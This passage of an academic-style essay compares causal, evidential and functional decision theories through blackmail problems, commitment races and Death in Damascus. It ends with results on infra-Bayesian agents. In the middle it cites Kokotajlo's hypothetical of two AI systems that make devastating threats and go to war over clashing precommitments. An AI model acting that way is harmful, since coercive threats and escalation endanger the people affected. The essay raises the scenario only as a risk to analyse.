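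Doubts like these can also change which policy is best. If d is her prior probability that the predictor puts a bomb in Left whatever he predicts, and she values her life at $10 million, always taking Left costs her about $10,000,000 × d. Taking Right on seeing a bomb is the better policy once d is above one in 100,000. Most people would surely put the chance of fraud higher than that, so even by UDT's standard they should pay the $100. Schmied agrees that someone who faced this in real life should rethink her assumptions and wonder whether she had gone crazy. But the thought experiment fixes her beliefs, so the doubts don't resolve MacAskill's objection, though they do show that a sensible updateless person would almost never take Left after seeing a bomb in it.

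Bentham's Bulldog offers a case in which the loss isn't rare at all. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates each sleeper to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time, and he wakes only the people he expects to do it. If waking is worth 1,000,000 to her and the leg 100,000, the two policies have these expected utilities:

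Cuts off her leg: 0.999 × (1,000,000 − 100,000) = 899,100

Keeps her leg: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

Under FDT, the sleeper cuts off her leg. The blogger thinks this is crazy, because she has been awake for thirty years and nothing she does now can make it more likely that she woke up. A defender of FDT can't reply that the sleeper will almost never face the choice, because 999 out of every 1,000 people with her policy will face it. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the traveller should pay because the driver's decision depended on whether she would pay has the same reason to think the sleeper should cut off her leg.

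## Blackmail by a predictor: environments that respond to the agent

The predictor in the Bomb case has no apparent reason for planting bombs, but a blackmailer wants money, so he has a reason to care whether his victim would pay. In the mechanical blackmail problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe near the end of their paper, the blackmailer has information that would cost him and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. He has written a program that he can't stop once it is running, and it will publish the information unless the agent wires him $1,000 within 24 hours. He doesn't want the information published, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she would pay. Starting it also sends her a letter, which she has just received.

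She pays under both CDT and EDT, because the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. She refuses under FDT, because the blackmailer's prediction depends on how her decision function responds to a letter. If the function returns "pay", she gets a letter and loses $1,000, and if it returns "refuse", she almost certainly never hears from him.

The problem generalizes one in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, where the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has read its source code can release a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million, and he demands $100 million to keep it inactive. He is very cautious and releases the virus only when he is quite sure that the AI will pay.

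### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

Suppose that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay, and threatens people who would refuse with probability e, by mistake. The expected losses are:

Pays: $1,000

Refuses: e × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.001, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an error rate of 0.0009, at which refusing costs $900 on average. At that rate, an agent who follows FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, although she can tell that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, but $1,100 at 0.11%.

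The blackmailer might also overlook some people who would pay. If he threatens them with probability t, refusing is the better policy when

e / t < demand / damage

With the figures above, FDT tells the agent to refuse only if the blackmailer threatens payers more than 1,000 times as often as refusers. In the stock-market case, if we take the damage to be exactly $150 million, the ratio only has to be more than 1.5. Someone who sends letters at random threatens both groups equally often, so an agent who follows FDT pays him any demand smaller than the damage. FDT therefore sometimes recommends giving in to blackmail, depending on how closely the threat follows the agent's policy.

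### Would another choice have done better?

An agent who paid the blackmailer has nothing to regret if we keep the threat in place and change only her response, because refusing would have cost her another $999,000. But if we also reconsider whether the blackmailer would have threatened her, refusing would have saved her $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that, with a perfect predictor, both ways of imagining a different choice include something impossible. Either the agent refuses after the predictor has forecast that she would pay, or she never received the letter she is holding. They think the second way is more useful, because people who reason that way don't get blackmailed.

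Consider someone who refused after the blackmailer misjudged her, and lost $1,000,000. If we hold the threat fixed, paying would have saved her $999,000. If we instead let the threat depend on her policy, the answer is the same, because he threatens everyone who would pay. Refusing has the better result only when we average her loss with the results of all the refusers he left alone. To defend her choice, we have to let the threat vary with her policy and also judge that policy by its expected result rather than the result she actually got.

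Comparing only the people who receive a letter can mislead us in the other direction as well. In XOR blackmail, another problem from the same paper, there is a rumour that the agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if she either has no termites and would pay, or has termites and would refuse. Recipients who pay therefore all have sound houses, and those who refuse all have termites.

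An evidential reasoner therefore pays. But her payment does nothing about termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, the average losses over everyone the predictor investigates are:

Pays: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

Refuses: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

She refuses under both CDT and FDT. In both problems, her policy affects whether she gets a letter, but it affects whether she faces the damage only in mechanical blackmail.

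### Regret against an opponent who reacts

The two ways of asking whether another choice would have done better correspond to the two measures of regret from online learning. External regret, the ordinary kind, keeps the opponent's moves as they were, while policy regret includes how he would have reacted to different ones. In the notation of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, slightly simplified, they are:

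Ordinary regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = max over a of Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here a₁, …, aₜ are the player's moves up to round t, and uₜ is her payoff in that round, which can depend on all of those moves. The alternative, a, is a single move repeated in every round. The first formula calculates her payoff from playing a as if the opponent still reacted to the moves she actually made. Arora, Dekel and Tewari pointed out this oddity in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*.

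Suppose the player plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies her previous move. In each round, she gets 5 if she defects while the opponent cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if she cooperates while the opponent defects.

If she always defects, she gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The opponent cooperated once and then defected 99 times. Against those moves, always cooperating would have earned 3, so her ordinary regret is zero. But if she had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have too, and she would have earned 300. Her policy regret is 300 − 104 = 196.

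| Player's policy | Total payoff | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The player who always cooperates has an ordinary regret of 200, because defecting every time against an opponent who cooperated 100 times would have earned 500. She could in fact have earned 302 by defecting only in the last round, but policy regret, as defined here, compares her only with players who repeat one move.

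*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that against some opponents, no player can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low over a long game. Tit-for-tat is one such opponent. Each time the player cooperates, her ordinary regret rises by at least 1, so she can keep it low only by defecting in almost every round, which earns her little more than 1 a round.

Someone who pays a blackmailer $1,000 every week is in the same position as the player who always defects. Each payment was the best response to that week's threat, so after a year she has lost $52,000 but her ordinary regret is zero. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an algorithm that achieves low regret in a similar way. It finds a move that the opponent always punishes in the next round, regardless of what the player does in that round, and keeps repeating that move. Its results are terrible, but its regret is low because every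 alternative would have done equally badly against the same punishments.

The two measures need not conflict when the opponent is pursuing his own interests. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* shows that the conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that a change in the other player's last few moves has little effect on what they do next. Tit-for-tat isn't stable, because a single defection by the other player switches its next move from cooperation to defection. The mechanical blackmailer isn't stable either, because he is certain to threaten the agent but would leave her alone if she became someone who would refuse.

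### Where the comparison with a single threat fails

Tit-for-tat reacts to moves the player has already made. If she knows her opponent is using it, she can cooperate under CDT in every round but the last, because cooperating now causes her opponent to cooperate in the next round. The mechanical blackmailer, however, acts before his victim does. When the letter arrives, refusing to pay can't change whether he sent it, and the victim won't meet him again. A causal reasoner can therefore agree that policy regret is the better measure in a repeated game and still pay the blackmailer.

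A player in a long game can also experiment. She can cooperate for several rounds, see how the opponent responds and change course if the results are bad. Someone who gets a single letter can't find out what refusing is worth by trying it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari have an example that comes closer to the letter recipient's situation. From the second round on, the player loses 1 in every round if her first move was a certain move y, and loses nothing if it was any other move. For y, the opponent chooses a move that she has some chance of making first. Her ordinary regret is zero, because no later move affects her losses, but if she happened to start with y, her policy regret grows by 1 every round and she can't stop it.

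That example also shows the limits of policy regret as a guide to action. In round 50, she may know that she should have started differently, but this doesn't tell her what to do now, since she can't change her first move. Policy regret scores a whole sequence of moves. We would need a separate argument to show that the agent with the letter should act as the best sequence, or the best policy, requires.

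### An option that is no longer open

Schwarz thinks there is no good argument of that kind. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people extremely reliably, but not infallibly, and the victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, she should refuse because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for her, since somebody is already blackmailing her.

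One reader correctly objected that under FDT she would pay if the demand were small enough and the blackmailer made enough mistakes. If ruin is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay, she refuses to pay $1 only if he threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Schwarz accepted that the answer depends on the error rate, but his objection requires only one case in which the blackmailer is accurate enough.

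Another defender of FDT argued that Schwarz was wrong to assume that the person holding the letter is real, because if she would refuse, she is very probably just a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. This seems right, because the blackmailer can consider what the recipient would do without there being anyone who could wonder whether she is real.

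Schwarz also notes that, oddly, FDT rates refusing highly because of situations in which the agent gets no letter and so has nothing to refuse. Normally, we evaluate an act by looking at situations in which the agent does it. He concludes that FDT can't be a version of CDT with an unusual view about what would happen if she refused, because whatever else would happen, she would be refusing. FDT evaluates an output of her decision function, and most of that output's value comes from cases in which she never acts on it.

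Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They say an agent should allow for the possibility that she would have observed something different if her action were different. Schwarz concedes that he can't refute them from neutral premises, and he doesn't think they can refute him either. Both sides agree that, before the letter arrives, she should bind herself to refuse if she can. Schmied says the same of a similar case.

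### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz would get the benefits of refusing by changing what the agent cares about, as he suggested for the hitchhiker and the twins. In his version, Stormy considers blackmailing Donald over an indiscretion, and both will suffer if it becomes public. If Donald is so proud that he would rather they both suffer than give in, he refuses under CDT. Stormy can foresee this, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have given people such desires.

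We can calculate how vengeful the agent in the mechanical blackmail problem would have to be. Suppose she values each dollar that the blackmailer loses at s dollars of her own, and minds each dollar he gains by the same amount:

Refuses: −1,000,000 + 1,000,000s

Pays: −1,000 − 1,000s

She refuses if s is above 999/1,001, or about 0.998, which means she has to want to hurt him almost as much as she wants to keep her own money. In the stock-market case, the demand is much larger relative to the damage, so s only has to be above 0.2.

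This agent refuses because she prefers the result of refusing, so her choice is rational by the act-level standard. If the blackmailer can read her preferences, she is as protected as someone who follows FDT. Refusers' success therefore doesn't show that they have a better decision procedure, since some of them may only have different desires.

The two agents can behave differently, however, because the vengeful agent ignores how accurate the blackmailer is. If he sends letters to everybody, she gives up $1,000,000 to spite him even though her character did nothing to deter him, while an agent who follows FDT and cares only about money pays the $1,000. Someone designing an agent to keep her money safe would have to make her pride depend on the blackmailer's accuracy.

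A reader of Schwarz's essay objected that changing the agent's desires abandons the distinction between goals and strategies, and with it any standard for evaluating decision theories. The objection has some force, because describing a person who cares about something else doesn't tell us what someone who cares only about money should do. But Schwarz thinks the purely selfish victim should pay, and he uses the vengeful one only to explain why successful people in the real world often refuse.

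### The blackmailer as another player

The defender of FDT who proposed its "pragmatic" version in 2026 also argues that some predictors turn a decision problem into a game. The predictor in the standard version of Newcomb's problem forecasts what the agent will do and fills the boxes out of sight, while the mechanical blackmailer forecasts what she would do if she got a letter and then decides whether to send one. According to this argument, any predictor who acts on a forecast like the blackmailer's is in effect another player, and we can always give him preferences that make his actions the best response to what he predicts.

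The same essay recasts the Bomb case as a ransomware attack. An extortionist can lock up a company's data and demand $100. If the company refuses, he has wasted his work and attracted the police, so he attacks only companies that he expects to pay. A company that never pays is almost always safe, but occasionally he misjudges one and it loses its data. Game theorists are used to strategies that do badly in one branch of a game in order to do well in the others, so on this view the refusal that looks insane to critics of FDT is ordinary.

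This makes refusing easier to understand, but it doesn't show that refusing is rational, because game theorists have the same disagreement. Suppose we solve the blackmail game by working backwards. Once the victim has the letter, she does better by paying. The blackmailer knows this, so he sends it. The game also has a second solution, in which she refuses any threat and he never makes one. Neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. Many game theorists reject this solution because it depends on a refusal that would be against her interests if he did threaten her. The essay concludes that critics judge the branch and defenders judge the policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

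Treating the blackmailer as a player does help in another way, because it lets us ask where his error rate comes from. He gains $1,000 from a victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 on one who refuses. Suppose he threatens every payer in a population and 5% of the refusers. If 1% of the population would refuse, then for each person in it he makes:

0.99 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 990 − 500 = $490

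He stays in business, and the refusers lose $50,000 each on average, when a policy of paying would have cost them $1,000. But if half the population would refuse, he makes:

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 500 − 25,000 = −$24,500

The blackmailer then has to become far more accurate or give up, and refusing becomes the better policy. So the best policy for one person can depend on how many others refuse. If the agent thinks most of the others run the same decision function as she does, under FDT she can treat their refusals as varying with her own. If she thinks they decide independently, she has to treat their behaviour as fixed, and if nearly all of them pay, she should pay too.

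### When the blackmailer can commit first

So far, the blackmailer has adapted to his victim. He could also try to make her adapt to him. *The Blackmail Equation* sets out a model of Yudkowsky's in which a baron considers blackmailing a countess over their affair. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. If she pays, 10 passes from her to him. He can choose among four tactics:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
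|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Always reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Never reveal | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic, and the countess pays. It doesn't matter how much carrying out the threat would hurt him, because he expects never to have to do it. But he wins only because she treats his tactic as fixed and he knows that she does. If he instead had to treat her refusal as fixed, he would lose 100 by threatening her and nothing by leaving her alone. They can't both be right that the other will adapt.

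The mechanical blackmailer could attempt the same thing by committing himself to threaten everyone, whatever he predicts. This table gives his payoff first and the agent's second:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens only predicted payers | $1,000, −$1,000 | $0, $0 |
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

If the blackmailer has committed himself and the agent knows it, refusing no longer protects her, and she does better by paying. If she has committed herself to refusing and he knows it, he does better by threatening only people who would pay. One reader of *The Blackmail Equation* summed this up as "Who precommits first wins." Another answered that an agent whose program already determines what it will do never commits itself at a particular moment. The outcome depends on whether the other player learns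 the agent's strategy in time to respond.

A third reader suggested that the countess be more selective. She should refuse anyone who wouldn't have threatened her if she were certain to refuse, and pay only those who would threaten her regardless. But she should also refuse anyone who became that stubborn, or was made so by someone else, in order to exploit this exception. This removes the reward for becoming stubborn if blackmailers can foresee her response and she can tell how they became stubborn. If she is wrong about either condition, she and the blackmailer both lose.

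Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions have a reason to commit as early as possible, but that committing too soon can end in disaster. Such agents give in to credible threats because they ignore how a threat came about, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. On Kokotajlo's account, an agent can lose the race by learning of the other's commitment before making its own, even if the two have never met, so committing first doesn't have to mean committing earlier in time. This puts each agent under pressure to commit before it has thought very hard.

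Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo admits that worries about reputation usually keep people from behaving this way, but thinks such worries might restrain AI systems less, partly because AI systems could make more devastating threats.

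The agent and the blackmailer each want to set a policy that the other will respond to. If both follow FDT, each has the same reason not to adapt, and FDT by itself doesn't determine which of them should give way.

Some defenders of logical decision theories propose giving in at random, just often enough that making threats doesn't pay. The mechanical blackmailer profits on average only if the chance of payment is above about 99.9%. Suppose the agent refuses one threat in 500, using a random device that he can't predict. A threat is then worth this much to him:

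0.998 × 1,000 − 0.002 × 1,000,000 = −$1,002

If he cares about his average profit, he leaves her alone. If he threatens her anyway, she loses $2,998 on average, whereas always refusing would have cost her $1,000,000. So she can deter a blackmailer who adapts, and she risks much less than she would by always refusing if he turns out not to adapt. But a blackmailer who has already committed to threatening her will still do so, and against him she would lose less by always paying.

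## Death in Damascus: an environment that defeats every choice

The mechanical blackmailer leaves an agent alone if he foresees that she would refuse to pay. In Death in Damascus, the predictor finds her whatever her policy is. Gibbard and Harper introduced the case to decision theory in 1978 with an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death at his door. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

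In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death predicts people perfectly and works from a book of appointments, each with a person, a day and a city. If the agent is in the listed city on the day, she dies. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Death has told her the day but not the city. If we count dying in Damascus as zero, her payoffs are:

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
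|---|---|---|
| She stays in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She flees to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Since Death is never wrong, she always ends up with either $0 or −$1,000.

### Expecting to stay is a reason to flee

Let q be the agent's probability that Death will go to Damascus. Her choice has no effect on the appointment book, so under CDT the two options are worth:

Stay: 1,000,000(1 − q)

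Flee: 1,000,000q − 1,000

A causal reasoner can choose in Newcomb's problem without an opinion about what is in the opaque box. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* points out that in a case like this one, she needs an opinion about where Death will be. Because Death predicts her perfectly, q must equal her probability that she will stay, so whichever act she expects to perform, she has a reason to perform the other. If she is sure that she will stay, staying is worth nothing and fleeing is worth $999,000. If she is sure that she will flee, fleeing is worth −$1,000 and staying is worth $1,000,000.

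Yudkowsky and Soares describe four ways her repeated changes of mind could end. She could ride to Aleppo while still believing that she will stay in Damascus. She could recalculate all night, until Death arrives. She could give up after a few rounds and act on her latest result. Or she could settle into uncertainty about what she will do, the solution Joyce defends.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, sets out Joyce's account step by step. Suppose she begins 90% confident that she will stay. Staying is then worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000. She believes that she acts rationally, so this result is evidence that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo. Her calculation didn't include that evidence, so she lowers q and calculates again. As long as she adjusts her beliefs gradually and never jumps to certainty, she ends up where the options are equally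 good:

1,000,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q − 1,000

q = 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005

At a credence of 50.05% in staying, both options are worth $499,500 and she has no reason to revise her beliefs again. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, which is the figure if the $1,000 is a bonus for staying rather than a cost of fleeing.)

This tells her what to believe, but she still has to go somewhere. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce says that she may rationally stay or flee. Suppose she decides by a mental coin toss, weighted to match her credences, and Death can foresee the result. She then flees 49.95% of the time, which costs her $499.50 on average, and she always dies.

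She can also foresee that once she settles on a city, she will think the other would have been better. Arntzenius (2007) proposes in *No Regrets* that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting her decision. He argues that standard EDT violates this maxim and standard CDT does not. Joyce rejects the maxim. Levinstein and Soares read Arntzenius as holding that in unstable cases, CDT determines only what the agent should believe. They find this unsatisfying in a theory meant to guide action.

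Joyce's account does better in other unstable cases. In Andy Egan's example, the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to her if she isn't a psychopath and −990 if she is, and that her probability of being one equals her probability of pressing. The balance point is then a 1% chance of pressing. Levinstein and Soares accept that this is close to the right answer.

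A causal theorist can't easily remove the instability by rewording the theory. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow argues that a principle orthodox CDT satisfies is enough, with a few minimal assumptions, to produce unstable choices. Suppose that the agent's choice doesn't affect whether some event happens, and that two acts are equally rational if it doesn't happen. Under the principle, she should rank the acts by how they compare if the event does happen.

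### Staying because Death will be there anyway

Under FDT, the agent stays. If her decision function returns "stay", the book lists Damascus, and she dies but loses no money. If it returns "flee", the book lists Aleppo, and she dies and loses the $1,000 fare. An evidential reasoner also stays, because each choice is conclusive evidence that Death will be in the same city.

Gibbard and Harper thought that whatever the man chooses will turn out to be wrong, because if he dies in Aleppo, he would have lived had he stayed in Damascus. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that he would have lived only if a perfect predictor had made a mistake. In their view, if he had decided differently, the book would have listed a different city.

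The two sides disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, but there a causal reasoner is at least content with her choice. In Damascus she follows her theory correctly and still prefers whatever she isn't going to do. She can less easily claim, as two-boxers do, that she is a rational person in a bad situation, because a follower of FDT in the same situation loses $499.50 less on average. She could reply that this difference is small and that, on Joyce's account, she may stay too.

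### A coin that Death cannot foresee

Arif Ahmed made the difference much larger in a 2014 paper called *Dicing with Death*. Suppose someone offers the agent a truly random coin for $1. She will stay if it lands heads and flee if it lands tails. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin, but not how it will land. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of surviving, and her expected payoff is

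0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499,499

Under FDT and EDT, she compares this with the $0 she would get by staying, so she buys the coin and would pay up to almost half a million dollars for it.

A causal reasoner never buys it. Since the coin only chooses between the two cities, it is worth the average of staying and fleeing, minus $1. That average doesn't depend on where she thinks Death will be:

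½ × [1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000,000q − 1,000] = $499,500

The better of two options can't be worth less than their average, so one city is always worth at least $499,500 to her, which is $1 more than the coin. Lu reproduces Ahmed's proof that this holds for any fee, however small.

Yudkowsky and Soares call her refusal "wildly irrational". She is certain she will die unless she buys the coin, but she chooses as though she had about an even chance of surviving without it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would really refuse to buy it.

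Schwarz reports that most causal theorists deny that CDT gets this case wrong. His own reply, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, begins with how an undecided agent ends up in one city or the other. Something has to break the tie, and whatever it is will look random to her. Ahmed assumes that Death can foresee how she breaks the tie but not how the coin lands. Schwarz also considers the other possibilities. In his version, going to Aleppo is free. With survival worth $1,000,000 and a $1 coin, and with the causal reasoner left undecided, the average payoffs are:

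| What Death can foresee | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | $500,000 | $499,999 |
| Only the coin | $500,000 | $0 |
| Only the tie-break | $0 | $499,999 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

The causal reasoner does better in two of these cases and worse only in the one Ahmed describes. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the story shows that causal reasoners generally do badly against Death. But one case is enough for a counterexample, and Schwarz goes on to discuss Ahmed's.

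He argues that if Death can foresee the tie-break, CDT doesn't tell her to remain undecided between the cities, and that no decision or state of indecision is stable. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, she compares each option with the value of her present state of mind. If Death knows how her indecision will end, being undecided means certain death, so going to either city or tossing the coin looks better. But she can't settle on a city, because she would then expect Death to be there. She can't settle on the coin either, because if she is certain that she will toss it, Death can only guess where she will be, and going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival without the fee.

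Schwarz admits that this is "a little awkward", but finds it plausible. Suppose the agent must give up her arms to use the coin. An evidential reasoner would still do so if she valued her life enough. But if she is confident that she will toss the coin, she can see that going straight to Aleppo would give her an even chance of surviving with her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that some option must be rational and can see that neither city is.

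He suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation here, or that it might need an extra rule for choosing among unstable states. If the rule ranks each state by how good the agent's prospects look when she is in it, deciding to toss the coin ranks highest. A causal reasoner with this rule would buy the coin, which answers the objection that she would refuse it. But the rule gives settling on Aleppo a score of zero because she would then expect Death to be there. Scoring a choice by what she would expect once she had settled on it is very close to EDT, so the repair gives up much of what made the theory causal.

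Lu instead argues that the case is incoherent or incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee everything the agent decides but not how a coin will land. After considering several explanations, Lu concludes that the intuition in favour of buying the coin is mistaken and that causal theorists can reasonably accept the odd result.

Elga (2020), in *Newcomb University*, gives another reason not to rely too heavily on intuition. In this short play, Professor Causey keeps touching electrical outlets that scan his brain. If an outlet predicts that he will touch it, it shocks him when he does and would shock him harder if he didn't. If it predicts that he won't, it is harmless and would play a pleasant tune if he touched it. Whatever an outlet predicts, he is better off touching it, but he always gets a shock. His colleague Professor Evidentia wants to shock a visitor today because this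 would be evidence that a machine spared the visitor twenty shocks last week. Both professors seem mad, but their situations have the same structure, and almost every decision theorist has to say that one of them is acting rationally.

Elga concludes that defenders of either theory must explain away at least one strong intuition. Readers may suspect, for example, that the outlets are ordinary. Someone who imagines meeting Death might similarly doubt that his predictions are always right, but this wouldn't help causal theorists much. If Death is right only 51% of the time, an agent who stays has an expected payoff of $490,000, so under FDT the coin is still worth buying.

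### The best reply, the best guarantee and the smallest regret

Death moves against the agent whatever she does. Different standards for choosing against an adversary can recommend different acts even in a simple case, so preparing for the worst, though it may seem natural, may not settle what she should do.

Suppose a merchant's goods would sell for $100 on the far side of a mountain pass, or for $30 at home. A robber may be waiting at the pass, and he takes everything that comes through. She can send all the goods, sell them all at home, or send 70% and sell the rest:

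| | Robber at the pass | Robber elsewhere | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | $0 | $100 | $0 | $30 |
| Sell everything at home | $30 | $30 | $30 | $70 |
| Send 70%, sell 30% | $9 | $79 | $9 | $21 |

The best reply to a fixed state is the option with the highest payoff given where the robber is. If he is elsewhere, she should send everything. Selling everything at home gives her the best guaranteed result, which is the highest of the options' worst results. Regret here means ordinary regret, not policy regret, so it is the difference between her result and the best option's result with the robber's location held fixed. Dividing the goods minimizes her largest possible regret.

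Now suppose an informer tells the robber her plan, and he waits at the pass whenever she sends anything. Each option then gives her its worst result. She gets $30 if she sells everything at home and $0 or $9 otherwise, so selling everything at home is her best choice. Regret is a poor guide here because it doesn't account for how the robber reacts to her plan.

In Death in Damascus without the coin, staying has the better worst result ($0, against −$1,000 for fleeing) and the smaller maximum regret ($999,000, against $1,001,000). By the standard of the best reply to a fixed state, she should go wherever Death isn't, so she can't settle on either choice.

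Randomising changes the answer if Death knows the probabilities she uses but not the result. If she stays with probability ½, she averages $499,500 whichever city he chooses, and no other probability guarantees as much. To minimise her largest expected regret, she should stay with probability 50.05%, which is also her credence at the balance point. These two figures match because both calculations balance the $999,000 she would lose by staying when she should have fled against the $1,001,000 she would lose by fleeing when she should have stayed.

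If Death can also foresee how the coin lands, the most she can guarantee herself falls from $499,500 to $0. Flipping a fair coin then affects only where she dies, and it costs her $500 on average plus the price of the coin, so she should stay. A worst-case standard therefore has to specify what the adversary knows when he moves.

It also matters whether we work out the worst case separately for each policy. Levinstein and Soares show this with a case called Death on Olympus, in which survival is worth $1,000 and the agent can go to either city for free. She can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets to talk to the gods, which she values at $1,501. Death again predicts where she will go:

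| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| She stays in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| She climbs Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are better than the mountain wherever Death is, so she doesn't climb it under any standard version of CDT. She also avoids it if she picks the option with the best worst case across the whole table, because she might lose $1 there. But Death will be wherever she goes, so she will get $0 in either city and $500 on the mountain. She climbs under FDT and EDT, and also if she compares worst cases but counts, for each choice, only what Death would do in response to it.

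### Testing agents that plan for the worst

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents that plan in this way. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and it judges a policy by the worst of them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working version in May 2026. It chooses the policy π that maximises

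min over Ψ(π) of [λ · E(f) + b]

Here f is the reward, Ψ(π) is the set of hypotheses, which can depend on the policy, and E is the expected value under one of them. λ is the weight of that hypothesis, and b is the value of possibilities that the agent's observations have ruled out. An ordinary Bayesian would drop those possibilities, but keeping them is meant to make the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, much as in UDT.

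Most of the tests use "bandits", which are choices between slot-machine arms. Aryal and colleagues first gave the infra-Bayesian agent the same single set of probabilities as a Bayesian agent, and the two behaved identically in four ordinary bandits.

Aryal and colleagues then used two arms whose chances of paying 1 change at every step in a way the agent doesn't know. The chance is between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, because its chance of paying is never below 0.4. Its expected loss compared with the better arm is at most 0.3 a step, while a Bayesian agent that always pulls the first arm could lose 0.5. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Bayesian agents began certain of one extreme possibility. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would make the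 same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent.

In this bandit, the best guarantee and the smallest maximum regret also come from different policies if the agent can randomise unpredictably. Pulling the 0.4–0.8 arm 62.5% of the time instead of always would reduce the agent's largest expected regret from 0.3 to about 0.19 a step, but would lower its guaranteed average from 0.4 to about 0.36.

In a Newcomb test with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one, the agent maximised its average winnings by one-boxing when the predictor was more than 55% accurate and two-boxing when it was less accurate. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown to be pessimistic about. It succeeded because its hypotheses allowed the prediction to depend on its policy. Aryal and colleagues report, without figures, that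 the same approach behaves optimally in Death in Damascus.

Their most informative test uses a trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has no probability for being in a risky world, while each Bayesian agent starts with one. Regret is measured against the best policy for someone who knows the world:

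| Agent | Chance that the world is risky | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian | 99% | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian | 99% | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Bayesian | 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

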